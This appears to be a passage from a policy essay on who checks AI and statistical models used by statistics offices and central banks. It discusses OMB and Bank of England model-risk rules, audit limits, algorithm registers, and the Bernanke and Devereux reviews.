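The OMB issued separate rules on government AI in April 2025. They require agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Agencies must also test "high-impact" systems, monitor them and provide human oversight. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An autocoder for job titles would rarely qualify, because no decision about the respondent depends on the code. A model that filled gaps in a population count is harder to classify. The count can affect how much money a town receives for services, but many other decisions come between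 the model and the money.

EU and US rules on AI both focus on decisions about individuals, so they largely do not cover errors in totals. That leaves statistical codes as the main protection for official figures. The same focus also weakens the argument for simply applying general AI rules to statistics offices.

### Rules for banks that do not bind the central bank

Commercial banks face stricter requirements for their models than central banks do. In 2023 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, set five principles for managing model risk, the chance of harm from a model that is wrong or misused. Banks must keep an inventory of their models and rank them by risk. They also need clear governance, sound model development and independent validation, and must limit the use of models with known weaknesses. A named senior manager is accountable for the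 whole framework.

The principles apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. They do not bind the Bank of England's economists. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk likewise covered the banks it supervised, not its own forecasts. Benford described policies on model risk at the Bank of England, but the Bank enforces them itself.

The difference helps protect the Bank's independence, because a supervisor that could punish the Bank for using a particular inflation model would gain influence over interest rates. But an outside expert can check whether the Bank validated a model and still leave the interest rate decision to the Bank. Central banks could adopt the standards they impose on others and publish an independent assessment of how well they meet them.

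### Who checks from outside

Statistics regulators can see how an AI-assisted figure was produced and judge whether users can rely on it. If the UK regulator withdraws a statistic's accreditation, the producer's reputation suffers, but the producer can keep publishing the statistic. The regulator's reviews usually start from a particular statistic or set of statistics, so a fault in a language model that several offices use could appear as several small problems in separate reviews.

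National auditors can examine algorithms across government. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine Dutch government algorithms, including a police system for predicting crime, and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. Agencies that had outsourced their algorithms often knew little about them. The Court was mostly concerned with harm to individuals, but its finding about outsourcing supports the argument that bought-in systems need specific rules. Auditors could also ask a statistics office about the model version, the contract and the evidence that the system works.

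Auditors have less access to monetary policy. The UK's National Audit Office can examine whether the Bank of England spends money well, but not the merits of its policy decisions. US law bars the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, from auditing the Federal Reserve's monetary policy deliberations and decisions. The European Court of Auditors examines how efficiently the ECB is managed. An auditor might therefore check whether a contract for an AI model was good value, but not how the model's forecast affected a policy vote. That question is left to legislators, who can ask policymakers directly but seldom have the staff to rerun a forecast.

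Algorithm registers are a starting point for outsiders who want to know which tools public bodies use. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard calls for public bodies to publish a record of tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect or interact directly with the public. The ONS published such a record for Survey Assist, which is used to ask respondents follow-up questions. An autocoder that runs in the background might not meet either criterion, even if it has more influence on the published table. Coverage has also been poor. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register had contained only 33 records that January.

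### What the Bernanke review could examine

An independent review can go much deeper than a register. UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022, far above what the Bank of England had forecast a year earlier. In 2023 the Bank's governing board asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review the Bank's forecasting. He made twelve recommendations in his April 2024 report.

Bernanke found that the Bank's forecasts had become less accurate, but that other central banks had made similar errors. He also found that some of the software staff used for forecasting was out of date, that the main economic model had serious weaknesses, and that years of makeshift repairs had made the whole system cumbersome. This left staff less time to explore what might happen if their main assumptions were wrong. He recommended modernising the software, replacing or thoroughly revising the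 model, and putting more weight on alternative scenarios.

The problems did not depend on AI, and nobody needed an AI-specific rule to find them. Bernanke could have asked the same questions about a machine-learning model: how accurate it had been, how staff adjusted its forecasts, whether they understood its weaknesses, and whether it left them enough time to think. The model's reviewer would also need saved versions of it, its past outputs and a record of when staff overrode its outputs. Without these records, the reviewer could compare forecasts with outcomes but could not tell whether the software or the staff had caused an error.

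The review also shows the limits of this approach. It came after the largest forecast errors in decades. The Bank commissioned it and set its scope, which covered forecasting and communication but not whether the committee had chosen the right interest rates. A regular review with a fixed scope would find problems sooner and make it harder for a central bank to avoid an awkward subject.

Statistics offices have had similar reviews. In June 2025 Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, reported on the ONS after a series of problems with its economic statistics. He attributed most of the problems to the office's own performance. He found that an interest in new and distinctive work had distracted it from its core statistics, and that senior managers had been reluctant to hear bad news. An office with those habits could adopt an excellent AI code and still ignore clerks who report that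 its autocoder is getting worse.

### Evidence that would show the rules fail

A serious AI error in a published figure would not by itself show that offices need new rules. If an office had never estimated its autocoder's bias, although it could easily have done so, it would have breached the existing UK Code, and the remedy would be better enforcement. But if an office had met every requirement and a vendor's unannounced update still produced a false fall in employment, the error would show a gap in the rules.

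Errors made without AI provide a baseline for judging whether AI needs special rules. After the ONS miscoded occupations, an error that did not involve AI, users waited nearly a year for revised data. If AI errors take about as long to find and correct as that kind of error, they are a reason to improve quality control in general. The case for special rules is much stronger if AI errors are larger, last longer or affect several offices at once.

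A regulator could look for such evidence without waiting for a scandal. It could choose 60 recent releases at random and ask each producer what AI it used, which version, who approved it and how large the error was. An outside team would then try to rebuild one table from each release. If all 60 passed, the true share of releases with a serious gap would probably be below 5%. If many failed because producers ignored clear duties, the regulator would need to be stricter. If many failed because producers could not get the information from a vendor, they would need better contracts or a law that obliges the vendor to supply it.

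Central banks would need a different test. An independent reviewer could take several past rate decisions and, without reopening the votes, ask staff to trace the AI-based evidence that policymakers received back to its source. If staff could not say which model had produced a signal about wages, or how accurate it had been, the bank's existing policies would have failed, even if the decision turned out well.

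The number of published corrections would be misleading on its own, because a low number could mean either that the rules work or that nobody is checking for errors. Regulators should also see offices' logs of errors caught before release. If several offices caught the same fault with their ordinary checks, that would be good evidence for Dumpert's view. If they found it only because a user complained, the case for AI-specific checks would be stronger.
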